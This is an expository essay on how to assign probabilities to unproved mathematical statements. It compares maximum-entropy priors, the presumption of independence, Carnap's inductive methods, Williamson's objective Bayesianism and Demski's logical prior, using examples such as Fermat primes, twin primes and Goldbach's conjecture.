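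Ordinary probability theory requires anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to give "67,867,967 is prime" a credence of 1 from the start. The LessWrong post *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements* avoids this by imagining a robot that isn't given the axioms. The robot is given the prime number theorem and the fact that large primes are odd, and it maximises entropy subject to those. It can then raise its credence from 5.5% to 11% when it learns that the number is odd, without violating the laws of probability.

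The post describes an imaginary timed game in which robots must eat only prime numbers. A robot that knows all of number theory tests each number thoroughly and runs out of time, but one with a few well-chosen facts does well. Somebody has to choose those facts, though, much as somebody had to choose the list of basic statements. The post also acknowledges that the robot must still know every consequence of its facts in plain true-or-false logic, which can take too long to work out.

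In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks what it means to give a fixed number a percentage chance of being prime. He took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to a million, and gave the result, 1,006,441, a 7% chance of being prime. It turned out to be prime. Gowers stands by the 7% because the way he picked the number favours neither primes nor composites, and about 7% of numbers picked in such ways are prime. A probability of one half would have scored better on this number, but much worse on average over many like it.

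### Is there another Fermat prime?

The same density gives a credence in a conjecture about infinitely many numbers. The Fermat numbers are F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1, and the conjecture is that none after F_4 is prime. The first five, F_0 to F_4, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, all prime. Euler showed in 1732 that 641 divides F_5. According to Boklan and Conway, every Fermat number from F_5 to F_32 is composite, and F_33 was the first whose status was still unknown in 2016.

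The logarithm of F_n is almost exactly 2^n × ln 2, so a typical number of that size is prime with probability 1/(2^n ln 2). For F_33 this is 1.7 × 10^−10, and it halves at every step after that. The expected number of further Fermat primes is therefore

1/(2^33 ln 2) + 1/(2^34 ln 2) + … = 1/(2^32 ln 2) ≈ 3.4 × 10^−10.

The probability that there is at least one can't be higher than this expected number.

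But Fermat numbers aren't typical of their size. Lucas showed in the nineteenth century that every prime factor of F_n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^(n+2), so F_33 has no prime factor below 2^35, or about 34 billion. By the formula for trial division, ruling out all those primes multiplies the credence that F_33 is prime by about 43, and the total for all the open Fermat numbers rises to 1.5 × 10^−8.

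But primes of the form that Lucas's result allows also seem to divide Fermat numbers much more often than unrelated numbers of the same size, which lowers the chance that a Fermat number is prime. Boklan and Conway argue that the two effects nearly cancel. They put the probability that F_n is prime at no more than about 4/2^n, which makes the total at most 4/2^32, or 9.3 × 10^−10.

Their argument relies on unproved conjectures, including a generalised Riemann hypothesis, and uses only part of what is known about the form of F_n. They acknowledge that using more would have lowered the bound. The factor of about three between their bound and the simple sum therefore means little, but all three estimates are tiny.

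The one-half rule gives "there is another Fermat prime" a credence of 1/2, more than a billion times the simple estimate. The maximum-entropy prior is even further off if its basic statements are "F_33 is prime", "F_34 is prime" and so on. With just 30 such statements, it gives a probability of 1 − 1/2^30 that at least one is true.

### Independent until shown otherwise

These calculations treat things as unrelated when nobody has found a relation between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the general rule. If you have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, use

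P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and revise this if you notice a relation. They say the rule isn't new and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in almost the same form in 2012.

The main example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number x near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is x + 2. If these events were independent, both numbers would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)^2. The most important correction is for parity: if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other small divisors lower that chance, and together the corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Adding up the corrected density gives about 8,250 twin prime pairs below a million, compared with the actual 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this reasoning gives that statement probability 1.

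The rule can also give less extreme answers. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that scrambles data into 256 bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each of the 2^256 inputs has a 1 in 2^256 chance of doing so, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

A reasoner applying the presumption of independence uses whatever they know about each quantity and assumes ignorance only of how the quantities are connected, while the one-half rule, or maximum-entropy prior, assumes ignorance of the quantities themselves. The maximum-entropy prior also treats unconnected statements as independent, but it starts each at 1/2, so it would give "x and x + 2 are both prime" a probability of 1/4 for every x. For x near 10,000, the correct figure is about 1.6%.

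Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. It can be off by chance, which is the only kind of error the probabilities account for. For example, the corrected density predicts 1.6 twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The estimate can also be wrong because the reasoner has missed a relation. The same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until you notice that one of the two is always even.

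Selling tickets on another Fermat prime at 3.4 × 10^−10 of a dollar each would be reckless, because the chance that the argument has missed a relation is surely much higher than one in three billion. A sensible price would account for that chance and still be far below 50 cents.

### The cubes that should have existed

Sometimes the missed relation reverses the answer. One example is the equation a^3 + b^3 = c^3, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers and b is no larger than a.

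1. For a given a, there are a possible sums, from a^3 + 1 to a^3 + a^3. They lie among the a^3 numbers just above a^3.
2. About 0.26a cubes lie in the same range.
3. If cubes and sums fall independently, the expected number of matches is a × 0.26a / a^3 = 0.26/a.
4. Added up over every a, these terms grow without limit, though slowly. They come to about one solution for a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million.

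The presumption of independence therefore gives probability 1 to the existence of a solution, but by Fermat's last theorem there are none. A commenter on the post about the number-eating robot pointed out this case, and the post's writer conceded that such a robot would probably be certain of something false.

A search up to a million would only have hinted at the problem, because with three solutions expected, the chance of finding none is e^−3, or about 5%. The explanation is a formula that turns any solution into another, much larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones. Step 4 is therefore wrong to treat different values of a as independent chances, and correcting this takes the credence from 1 to 0.

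Most revisions are much smaller. The same count gives a 2.8% chance that a^4 + b^4 = c^4 has a solution, and Christiano and colleagues work through several corrections.

| What the reasoner notices | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution whose terms share a factor comes from a smaller one | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers both crowd towards the bottom of their range | 1.7% |
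| Fourth powers leave only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

There is no solution here either, so the last two corrections moved the estimate away from the truth, even though they were valid. Correct theorems could also move the maximum-entropy prior away from the truth. Checking more small cases soon lowers the estimated chance of a solution to about 0.01%.

The naive count can also be more accurate than an expert's conjecture. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solutions in positive integers. The count predicts infinitely many, but very far apart. Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest is 95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4.

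We don't know how often such reasoning fails. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often the arguments are right, and the researchers admit that without a formal standard they can't rule out having been too easily convinced.

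### Why mathematicians believe unproved statements

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18, but Gowers thinks there is much stronger evidence from a model that treats the primes as numbers picked at random, at the density of the primes, after discarding those with small divisors. The model predicts roughly how many ways there are to write each even number as a sum of two primes, including about twice as many for multiples of 3 as for other even numbers. Tables of the counts match these predictions closely. A single success at 10,000,000 proves little, because a number that large would almost certainly be a sum of two primes even if the conjecture failed somewhere else, but thousands of accurate predictions would be very hard to explain if the model were wrong.

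Gowers suggests that a credence in a mathematical statement is about reasons. His no-coincidence principle is that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 7 stopped appearing in π after some point, there would have to be a reason. Nobody has found any hint of one, so we can be confident that 7 keeps appearing.

He also gives a case in which this reasoning goes wrong. The number e^(π√163) is

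262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) lies within 10^−12 of a whole number because it equals 640,320^3 + 744 plus some extremely small terms. To someone who doesn't know the relevant number theory, it looks like an arbitrary combination of constants, and the chance of its being so close to a whole number seems negligible. Gowers thinks that betting against the near miss would still have been reasonable for such a person.

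An obvious objection is that "there is probably no reason" itself assigns a probability to something already fixed. Gowers replies that we judge a possible coincidence by placing it in a class whose members rarely have explanations. This is a good description of what mathematicians do, but it makes the credence depend on the class. Someone who knows that 163 is a special number in algebra will choose a different class. The choice at least draws on knowledge of the subject, unlike a list of basic statements that a robot happens to have collected.

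### Why there is no formal version

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for arguments that fall short of proof, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. Among their requirements are that:

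- the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates;
- a proof that a quantity can't be negative keeps its estimate from being negative;
- irrelevant or repeated arguments change nothing;
- with no argument connecting X and Y, the estimate for XY is the product of their estimates.

They know of no estimator that meets all their requirements. One bad estimator they describe takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. For a statement that has been neither proved nor refuted, that midpoint is one half, so the one-half rule is a special case of this estimator. The rule fails the first requirement because it is incoherent.

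Treating everything as independent doesn't work either. In a small logic circuit with three input bits, where two parts share an input, assuming independence gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1, but the correct value is 2/8. An estimator can do better by tracking correlations, but the best version the researchers found often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

Keeping out bad arguments is also hard. If the estimator let people prove any property of the primes and then treat the primes as otherwise random, they could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing the property carefully. Mathematicians use judgement to reject such tricks, and nobody has turned that judgement into a rule. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

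*A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2025, proposes a precise version of Gowers's principle. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, with no two inputs sharing an output. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, about 1,024 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be around 10^−445. Some circuits produce no such outputs because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

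The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short hint for every circuit with this coincidence, but accepts no hint for 99% of random circuits. The hint corresponds to Gowers's reason. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture would imply much stronger versions of itself.

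Some surprising facts need no explanation. Hilton, defending the conjecture in an online discussion, points out that if about a thousand possibilities each have a 1% chance, around ten should come true, and each one doesn't need its own explanation. The prime that Gowers got from the digits of 2^1200 is a coincidence of this kind.

The Alignment Research Center works on this problem because it wants to estimate the chance that a neural network will produce rare, catastrophic outputs that random testing would almost never find. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time by reasoning from a network's structure. It reports success on some simpler problems, such as estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. But it requires the method to be "mechanistic", a word for which it has no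 formal definition.

In one of its examples, a program takes n-bit inputs, and a rough argument from the program's structure gives an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because the runs establish only those 100 outputs and give no structural reason to expect the same from the rest. That may be the right approach for someone looking for explanations, but anyone betting on the next output should go with the sample.

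## Why does the maximum-entropy prior learn nothing from examples?

A robot that uses the maximum-entropy prior can't base a bet on a sample. Manfred illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in *A basis for pattern-matching in logical uncertainty*. Some people tell the robot that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are "odd", without saying what the word means, and ask how likely it is that 9 is "odd". The robot answers 50 percent, and when they protest that all the other numbers were odd, it replies that the other numbers weren't 9.

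The robot has counted correctly. Suppose its basic statements are "1 is odd", "2 is odd" and so on up to "100 is odd". Each row of the truth table is then one way of labelling each of those numbers odd or not odd.

1. There are 2^100 labellings, all equally likely.
2. The four facts leave the 2^96 labellings that mark 3, 5, 7 and 11 as odd.
3. Each of these has a partner that differs from it only at 9, and exactly one of the two marks 9 as odd.
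4. So half of the remaining labellings mark 9 as odd, and the probability is 1/2.

The number of facts makes no difference. If the robot knew the labels of the other 99 numbers, two labellings would remain, and 9 would still have probability 1/2. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for about 2 × 10^18 even numbers, but a robot with a separate basic statement for each even number would still assign probability 1/2 to the next one.

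Under maximum entropy, information about one subject doesn't change the probabilities for an unrelated one, and the prior treats any two statements as unrelated until a theorem connects them. Learning that 7 is odd therefore doesn't change the probability that 9 is odd. Hosni and Landes note that independent observations allow no learning from one to the next. Keeping unrelated subjects separate seemed to be a strength of maximum entropy, and Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise the whole method.

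### A general statement and its cases

Perhaps the robot only needs a theorem that connects the cases. Let Q(1) to Q(n) be statements about n different numbers, and let U be a general statement that implies all of them. Suppose the robot proves these n implications and nothing else. Like any statement with n untested consequences, U is true in one row and false in 2^n rows, so

P(U) = 1 / (1 + 2^n).

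Now the robot checks k of the cases and finds them all true. Only n − k cases are still open, so

P(U) = 1 / (1 + 2^(n−k)).

The next case is certain if U is true and has probability 1/2 if U is false, so its probability is 1/2 + P(U)/2. For n = 10, this gives:

| Cases confirmed | P(U) | Probability of the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,025 | 0.5005 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 0.515 |
| 8 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
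| 10 | 1/2 | – |

The robot does learn something, but very late. Each confirmed case doubles the odds on U, or adds one bit on komponisto's scale, because it is twice as likely if U is true as if U is false. That update is reasonable, but U starts at −n bits, so it needs n confirmations to reach even odds.

With a million cases, a thousand successes raise P(U) from about 10^−301,030 to about 10^−300,729. The probability of the next case exceeds 1/2 by half of this new P(U). As n grows, P(U) tends to 0 and the probability of the next case tends to 1/2, however many successes the robot has already seen.

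Even this small amount of learning happens only because the robot hasn't proved that the ten cases together imply U. It has proved only that U implies the cases, so in the last row of the table it still gives U probability 1/2 after confirming all ten. Suppose U simply says that all ten cases are true, and the robot proves this too. This rules out the possibility that U is false and all ten cases are true. P(U) becomes 1/2^(n−k), and the next case has probability exactly 1/2 at every stage, so the robot learns less from its examples after proving more about U.

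A tiny probability for U would be right if someone had chosen the labelling by tossing coins, because only one labelling in 2^n makes every case true. But mathematicians who ask whether every even number is a sum of two primes haven't picked the property that way, and the cases share a definition.

### Carnap's measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in his work on inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He called a sentence a state description if it specifies, for every individual, which properties it has and lacks. With "odd" as the only property, a state description is one complete labelling. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap rejected the seemingly obvious choice of giving every state description equal weight, because it makes learning from experience impossible.

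Instead, he gave equal weight to each possible total and divided each total's weight equally among the state descriptions with that total. The next table shows the result for three numbers.

| How many are odd | Number of labellings | Weight of each, all labellings equal | Weight of each, all totals equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

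Suppose the first two numbers turn out to be odd. Two labellings remain, and one of them marks the third number as odd. With equal weights on the labellings, the third number is odd with probability 1/2. With Carnap's weights, the probability is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4.

If s of the k cases examined so far were true, Carnap's weights give the next case a probability of (s + 1)/(k + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Laplace used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule gives Manfred's robot a probability of 5/6 that 9 is odd.

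In 1952 Carnap placed both measures in a larger family, his continuum of inductive methods. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives the formula for a single property:

P(next case is true) = (s + λ/2) / (k + λ).

The number λ can be anything from 0 to infinity. It has the same effect as adding λ imaginary cases to the sample, half of them true and half false. Setting λ = 2 gives the rule of succession, and infinite λ gives the maximum-entropy prior.

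| λ | After 4 successes in 4 cases | After 1,000 successes in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.643 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.519 | 0.955 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hosni and Landes describe λ as a measure of stubbornness. A reasoner with λ = 0 who has seen one odd number is recklessly certain that all numbers are odd, while no amount of evidence changes the mind of a reasoner with infinite λ.

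Carnap tried to find one value of λ for all of science, and neither he nor anyone else succeeded. Williamson counts this against the approach, because Carnap gave little guidance on how to choose. Hosni and Landes think it's an advantage, since different applications need different values.

We can reject infinite λ without settling this. Suppose a thousand cases are all true. A robot that gives each one probability 1/2 has a total logarithmic loss of 1,000 bits. The rule of succession gives the whole run a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 1,000/1,001 = 1/1,001, so its total loss is about 10 bits. The rule does worst when 500 cases are true and 500 are false, with a loss of about 1,005 bits. Compared with the rule, always assigning 1/2 therefore lowers the loss by at most about five bits over a thousand cases and can raise it by about 990.

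The rule of succession is also limited, because it learns only proportions. Carnap derived his continuum from a few conditions, including exchangeability, which requires that the probabilities not depend on which individuals had the property. Given that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are odd, the rule assigns probability 5/6 to "9 is odd" and also to "4 is odd". Given the correct labels for the numbers from 1 to 1,000, half of them odd, it assigns 1/2 to "1,001 is odd", because it can't learn that odd and even numbers alternate.

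Williamson agrees that exchangeability is often inappropriate. Manfred proposes instead to tell the robot how long the definition of "odd" is, so that it can favour simple patterns. (The people in his story then reveal that by "odd" they meant prime, so 9 wasn't odd after all.)

### Statements about every number

General statements in mathematics usually cover infinitely many cases, and even the rule of succession gives such statements probability 0. After k successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(k + m + 1) that the next m cases are all true. With the 2 × 10^18 confirmed cases of Goldbach's conjecture, the next case is almost certain, but the next 2 × 10^18 cases together have a probability of about 1/2. As m grows without limit, the probability falls to 0, as it does for every value of λ above 0.

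To assign probabilities to statements about all numbers, we need a rule for the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Haim Gaifman supplied one in 1964, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends it to richer languages. Gaifman's rule sets the probability of "every number satisfies Q" equal to the limit of P(Q(1) and Q(2) and … and Q(n)) as n grows. This works only if every object has a name, as the numbers do. If all labellings are equally likely, the probability that the first n numbers all satisfy Q is 1/2^n, so "every number satisfies Q" gets probability 0 and "some number satisfies Q" gets probability 1.

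Maximum entropy has no obvious meaning here, because a truth table for infinitely many numbers has infinitely many rows. In 2008 Barnett and Paris proposed reading "every number" as "every one of the first n numbers", maximising entropy for that finite problem, and then letting n grow. The answers don't always converge, and when they do, the limit sometimes violates the premises.

Williamson and his co-workers instead compare distributions over the whole infinite language. One distribution has greater entropy than another if, from some n onward, it has more entropy on statements about the first n objects. The reasoner then uses a permitted distribution if no other permitted one has greater entropy.

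Williamson conjectures that the two methods agree whenever the limit exists and satisfies the premises. He reports that the conjecture holds in several special cases, such as premises that use only one-place properties. *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture* (Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson, 2020) adds more cases.

With no premises at all, the distribution with the greatest entropy is the one that treats all labellings equally. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022), in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, prove that it gives probability 0 or 1 to every sentence that doesn't name a particular object. The proof is short if we take one result from Paris and Vencovská for granted, that sentences with no names in common are independent under this distribution. Let S be a sentence that contains no names. Then S has no names in common with itself,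 so it is independent of itself, and

P(S) = P(S and S) = P(S) × P(S).

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation.

A method meant to express ignorance makes the robot certain about every general question before it has any evidence. If the robot knows nothing about a relation R between numbers, it still gives probability 1 to "every number has R to some number" and probability 0 to "some number has R to every number".

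However many examples the robot confirms, the probability of "every number satisfies Q" stays at 0. Landes and colleagues show that maximising entropy gives the same result as Bayes' theorem if the premises started with a positive probability, as any consistent finite list of examples does under equal weights. Updating by Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of 0.

Unlike examples, a proof of a general statement changes the probability of every case. If someone adds the premise that "every number satisfies Q" has probability 0.7, Landes and colleagues' method puts 0.7 on the labelling in which every number satisfies Q and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over all labellings, so Q(1) gets 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. If the premise is a proved theorem, the 0.7 becomes 1, and so does the probability of every case. Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from 0. This method can, but only if someone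 supplies the general statement as a premise, so the robot accepts a general theorem once it is proved and gives it probability 0 until then.

The method gives no answer for some premises. One is "some number has the relation R to every number", which is true if R means "is less than or equal to", because 0 has this relation to every number. Given any distribution that satisfies the premise, we can get one with more entropy by moving the special number one place further down the list and averaging the new distribution with the old one. So no distribution has the most entropy, as with the hundred sevens somewhere in the digits of π.

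The axioms of arithmetic cause a related problem. For example, if x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z. If the robot treats "less than" as an unknown relation and weights all possibilities equally, three given numbers in a particular order violate this rule with probability 1/8. The chance that m separate triples all obey it is (7/8)^m, which tends to 0 as m grows, so the robot starts out giving the general rule probability 0. Landes and colleagues' results about premises with positive probability therefore don't apply to a robot that knows this rule.

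Williamson reports work with Landes and Rafiee Rad, still under review in 2023, which shows that a computer can settle a large class of these inferences. Their procedure treats general sentences with probability 1 as true and those with probability 0 as false, then fills in a truth table. This is faster, but it depends on the same early certainty about general questions. The class also excludes premises, such as the fact about "less than", that give a positive probability to something with probability 0 under equal weights.

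### Can observed frequencies enter as constraints?

Williamson has a reply to the charge that maximum entropy can't learn. He thinks Carnap was wrong to build learning into the logic, because how much a sample shows is a question for statistics. The reasoner should answer that question first and pass the result to the logic as a premise:

1. Examine a sample.
2. Find the narrowest confidence interval that one is willing to rely on, meaning a range calculated from the sample that is meant to contain the true frequency.
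3. Add the premise that each further case has a probability within that interval.
4. Maximise entropy.

If the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.8, the next case gets 0.7, the permitted value closest to one half.

We can test this on samples in which every case was true. The next table uses the standard exact method for 95% intervals, which gives a lower end of 0.025^(1/k) when all k cases are true.

| Successes so far | Lower end of interval | Williamson's probability for the next case | Rule of succession |
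|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The robot now learns, but its probability stays at 50 percent after Manfred's four examples and first changes at the sixth, or at the eighth with 99% intervals. The confidence level therefore plays much the same role as Carnap's λ, and "the narrowest interval one is willing to rely on" gives no more guidance on choosing it than Carnap gave on choosing λ.

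The reply works less well for general statements. Each new premise concerns only one case, so maximising entropy makes the further cases independent of each other. After 1,000 successes, the probability that the next 1,000 cases are all true is 0.025, whereas the rule of succession gives about 1/2. The probability that all of infinitely many cases are true is still 0.

The robot's prices also expose it to an avoidable loss. Before checking any cases, it will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if case 1,001 is true, with the price refunded if any of the first thousand cases is false. If all thousand turn out true, the robot then values the same ticket at 99.6 cents, and a bookmaker can sell it back at that price. The robot loses 49.6 cents whether or not case 1,001 is true. Williamson accepts that matching beliefs to frequencies means giving up Bayes' theorem as the general rule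 for updating. This is awkward because his main argument for the whole method is that it prevents avoidable losses.

A more basic difficulty is that confidence intervals assume a random sample. Mathematicians usually check the smallest cases first, and these needn't be typical. The number n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39. After these 40 successes, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.91, so the robot gives probability 0.91 to each of the next two cases. Both are false, since the values are 41 × 41 and 41 × 43. The rule of succession gives the first of them an even higher probability, 0.98. Even so, learning from this unrepresentative sample worked much better than not learning. Over all 42 cases, the rule's total logarithmic loss is about 15 bits, compared with 42 bits for a robot that always answers one half.

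Williamson's reply works best when the frequency comes from a theorem, as it does for the number-eating robot that maximises entropy subject to the prime number theorem. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* finds that maximum entropy can handle a wide range of statements about proportions, though not all those that a first-order language can express. But someone still has to decide which cases the frequency applies to. If 3, 5, 7 and 11 are a sample of all numbers, they are as much evidence about 4 as about 9, but if they are a sample of the odd numbers, they are evidence only about 9. The maximum-entropy prior provides no way to choose between these samples, because it doesn't depend on the internal structure of its basic statements.

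## Does a preference for simple statements repair the prior?

In *A basis for pattern-matching in logical uncertainty*, Manfred's repair is to give the robot one fact about the structure of its statements, which is that a number is "odd" if it passes a test that takes 14 characters to write. The people still don't tell the robot what the test is, but it raises its probability that 9 is "odd" from 50% to 65.1%.

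Manfred doesn't derive the 65.1%, so it's best to treat the figure as an illustration. But a count shows why the length matters so much. With 64 possible characters, there are 64^14 = 2^84 strings of 14 characters, so tests of this length can produce at most 2^84 of the 2^100 ways to label the numbers from 1 to 100. The hint therefore rules out at least 65,535 of every 65,536 labellings. Patterns with short tests, such as "n mod 2 = 1", remain possible, but most labellings have no description much shorter than the list of labels.

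Manfred would give equal weight to every valid 14-character test. Many of these are padded versions of shorter tests, so simple labellings get more weight than complicated ones. He admits that people don't choose their definitions at random from all possible strings. The robot would also need credences about which definitions people choose, and would need a theory of logical uncertainty to get them.

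In the story, "odd" turns out to mean prime, so the robot's guess about 9 loses 1.52 bits. A guess of 50% would have lost 1 bit, and the rule of succession's 5/6 would have lost 2.58. Manfred's approach also has an advantage over that rule because it can treat 4 and 9 differently, since the test "n mod 2 = 1" fits all four examples and excludes 4.

### Drawing a theory at random

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), extends the preference for short descriptions to whole theories, meaning sets of sentences. His prior comes from an imaginary process:

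1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process ever keeps it. Demski builds each sentence by choosing one symbol after another with fixed probabilities, which makes long sentences rare. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, simplifies this by giving each sentence a weight of 2^−length. If we measure length in bits, each extra bit halves the weight.

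These probabilities obey the laws of probability. Every sentence eventually comes up, and the process keeps every theorem because a theorem can't contradict a consistent set of sentences, so theorems have probability 1. If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes S, the process keeps whichever of S and "not S" comes up first, unless the sentences it has already kept settle the matter. Either way, it keeps exactly one of the two, so their probabilities add up to 1.

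A general law now has a chance from the start, because the process might draw it first. Let U be "every number satisfies Q", with a length of 20 bits. Its probability is then at least 2^−20, or about one in a million, however many numbers it covers. Suppose it is exactly that, and suppose each case is a coin toss if U is false. Each confirmed case then doubles the odds on U:

| Cases confirmed | P(U) |
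|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.999 |

Under the maximum-entropy prior, U needed as many confirmations as it had cases to reach even odds, so the preference for short sentences repairs that failure.

Demski's prior also depends less on which sentences someone chooses to list. Hahn wanted the probabilities to approach a limit as more sentences are added to the list, whatever the order, and he finds that Demski's prior does this. The notation still matters, because a language with a single symbol for "prime" makes laws about primes shorter. But if changing the notation adds at most ten bits to any sentence, it lowers a sentence's weight by a factor of at most 1,024, and ten confirmed cases can make up for that.

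Nobody can run the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives an approximation. To estimate the probability of A, a computer draws sentences until it gets A or "not A". After each draw, it spends a time t looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It then repeats the run with a larger t and counts how many runs end in A and how many end in "not A". Both counts start at one, so the first estimate for any sentence is one half. As t grows, the estimates approach the correct probability.

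This is useful to a robot with a deadline. If the proof of a statement is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the statement like one that has no proof, so its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. The robot can therefore be unsure of a theorem and grow more confident as it checks cases, although Demski says he can't make this precise without further assumptions. Hahn doubts that anyone could quickly compute the probabilities or update them on a new axiom.

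Demski also admits that confirming more and more cases doesn't make P(U) approach 1. One rival to U is the statement "0 is reachable, the number after a reachable number is reachable, every reachable number satisfies Q, but something doesn't satisfy Q." It implies every case Q(0), Q(1), Q(2), ..., but contradicts U. The axioms of arithmetic don't rule it out if they don't mention "reachable", so the process sometimes keeps it. No number of confirmed cases counts against it. If U starts at 0.01 and all such rivals together start at 0.001, confirming cases can't raise P(U) above 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91.

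### Nine numbers in ten

A different fault emerged at the December 2013 workshop. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes the goal as a prior under which each new record-breaking pair of twin primes slightly raises the credence that there are infinitely many such pairs. It presents Demski's prior as the best earlier proposal, but describes a problem on which that prior fails. Hahn credits Paul Christiano with noticing the problem.

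Suppose the robot knows nothing about Q except that exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100 satisfy it. It should then give probability 0.9 to Q(n) for any particular n in that range. Hahn's example of such an n is the last 100 digits of the whole-number part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. Nobody can work out this number, and there's no reason to think it special. But Demski's prior gives a probability of about 0.5 that this number satisfies Q.

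The process keeps Q(n) or "not Q(n)" with equal chances, because the two have nearly the same length and both are consistent with the 90% statement. In effect it tosses a fair coin for each number it comes to. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, about 10^99 numbers have failed, which is all that the 90% statement allows. The process must then accept Q(n) for the remaining 8 × 10^99. If it came to the numbers in random order, each would have a probability of

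0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9.

But it comes first to numbers with short descriptions. Hahn's number takes a dozen or so symbols to write, compared with about 100 digits for a typical number in this range, so Hahn's almost always gets a coin toss.

Hahn describes the prior as extremely confident that short statements are exceptions to the trend. This is too strong for any single statement, since a probability of 0.5 isn't confidence either way, but it is about right for a large collection. The prior implies about 500 exceptions among a thousand numbers with short descriptions, when we'd expect about 100. If 900 of the thousand satisfy Q, the prior's average logarithmic loss is 1 bit per number, compared with 0.47 bits for a robot that gives each one probability 0.9.

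One participant in the discussion thought Hahn had updated incorrectly, because if we toss a fair coin for every number and discard every result without exactly 90% successes, each number does get 0.9. Hahn answered that the process can also draw the statement the robot updates on, here the 90% statement. Take three statements, A, B and C, and let T, which stands in for the 90% statement, be "exactly one of A, B and C is true". Suppose A is short, T is a little longer, and B and C are very long, so the process usually settles A first, then T, then B and C.

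1. A comes out true or false with probability 1/2 each.
2. T then also gets an even chance, whichever way A came out.
3. If A and T are both true, B and C are false. If A is false and T is true, either B or C is true, with equal chances.
4. Among the results where T is true, A is therefore true half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each.

The updating here is correct, but A still gets probability 1/2 when it should have probability 1/3 by symmetry. The error is in step 2. If all three statements were coin tosses, T would be half as likely with A true as with A false, and the process does not account for this.

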